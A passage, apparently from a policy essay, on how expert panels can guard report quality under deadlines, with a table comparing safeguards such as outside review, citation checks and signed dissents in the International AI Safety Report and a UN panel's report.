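A panel with a fixed deadline should begin with the checks that take days: tracing the summary, running the references through software, inviting dissents and writing a few forecasts. The second team comes next and can work alongside the first. Outside review takes longest, but it is the safeguard most likely to find a study the authors don't know about. A panel that skips it before publication should at least hold it immediately afterwards and publish the comments. The delays in the table are rough estimates for a report of the UN Panel's length.

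| Failure | Safeguard | Delay to publication | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors overlook evidence or ignore an objection | Outside review with published comments and review editors | About a month | Outside review, but the report doesn't show the comments | No outside review described; consultation to follow |
| Summary goes further than the chapters or sources | Section numbers and an audit by people who didn't write it | One to two weeks | References in the main text | References in the body, none in the summary |
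| Weak evidence looks as good as strong evidence | GRADE or a similar rating | Two weeks or more | Marks sources with industry ties | No ratings |
| Agreement hides dissent | Signed minority statements | A few days | Advisory panel members had this right in the first editions | General disclaimer only |
| All the authors share a blind spot | Second team on the main questions | Little, if it works at the same time | None described | None described |
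| Predictions are too alarming or too reassuring | Forecasts with Brier scores | A few days | Uses outside forecasts; no scores | No scores |
| Mistakes stay in the published text | Public address for errors and a list of corrections | None | Unclear | None described |
| Correct statements go out of date | Short updates with a change log | None | Two key updates in 2025 | Updates promised; first brief in September 2026 |
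| References are duplicated, wrong or invented | Citation-checking software, with a person to judge the results | A few days | Unclear | Duplicates and an untraceable reference remain |
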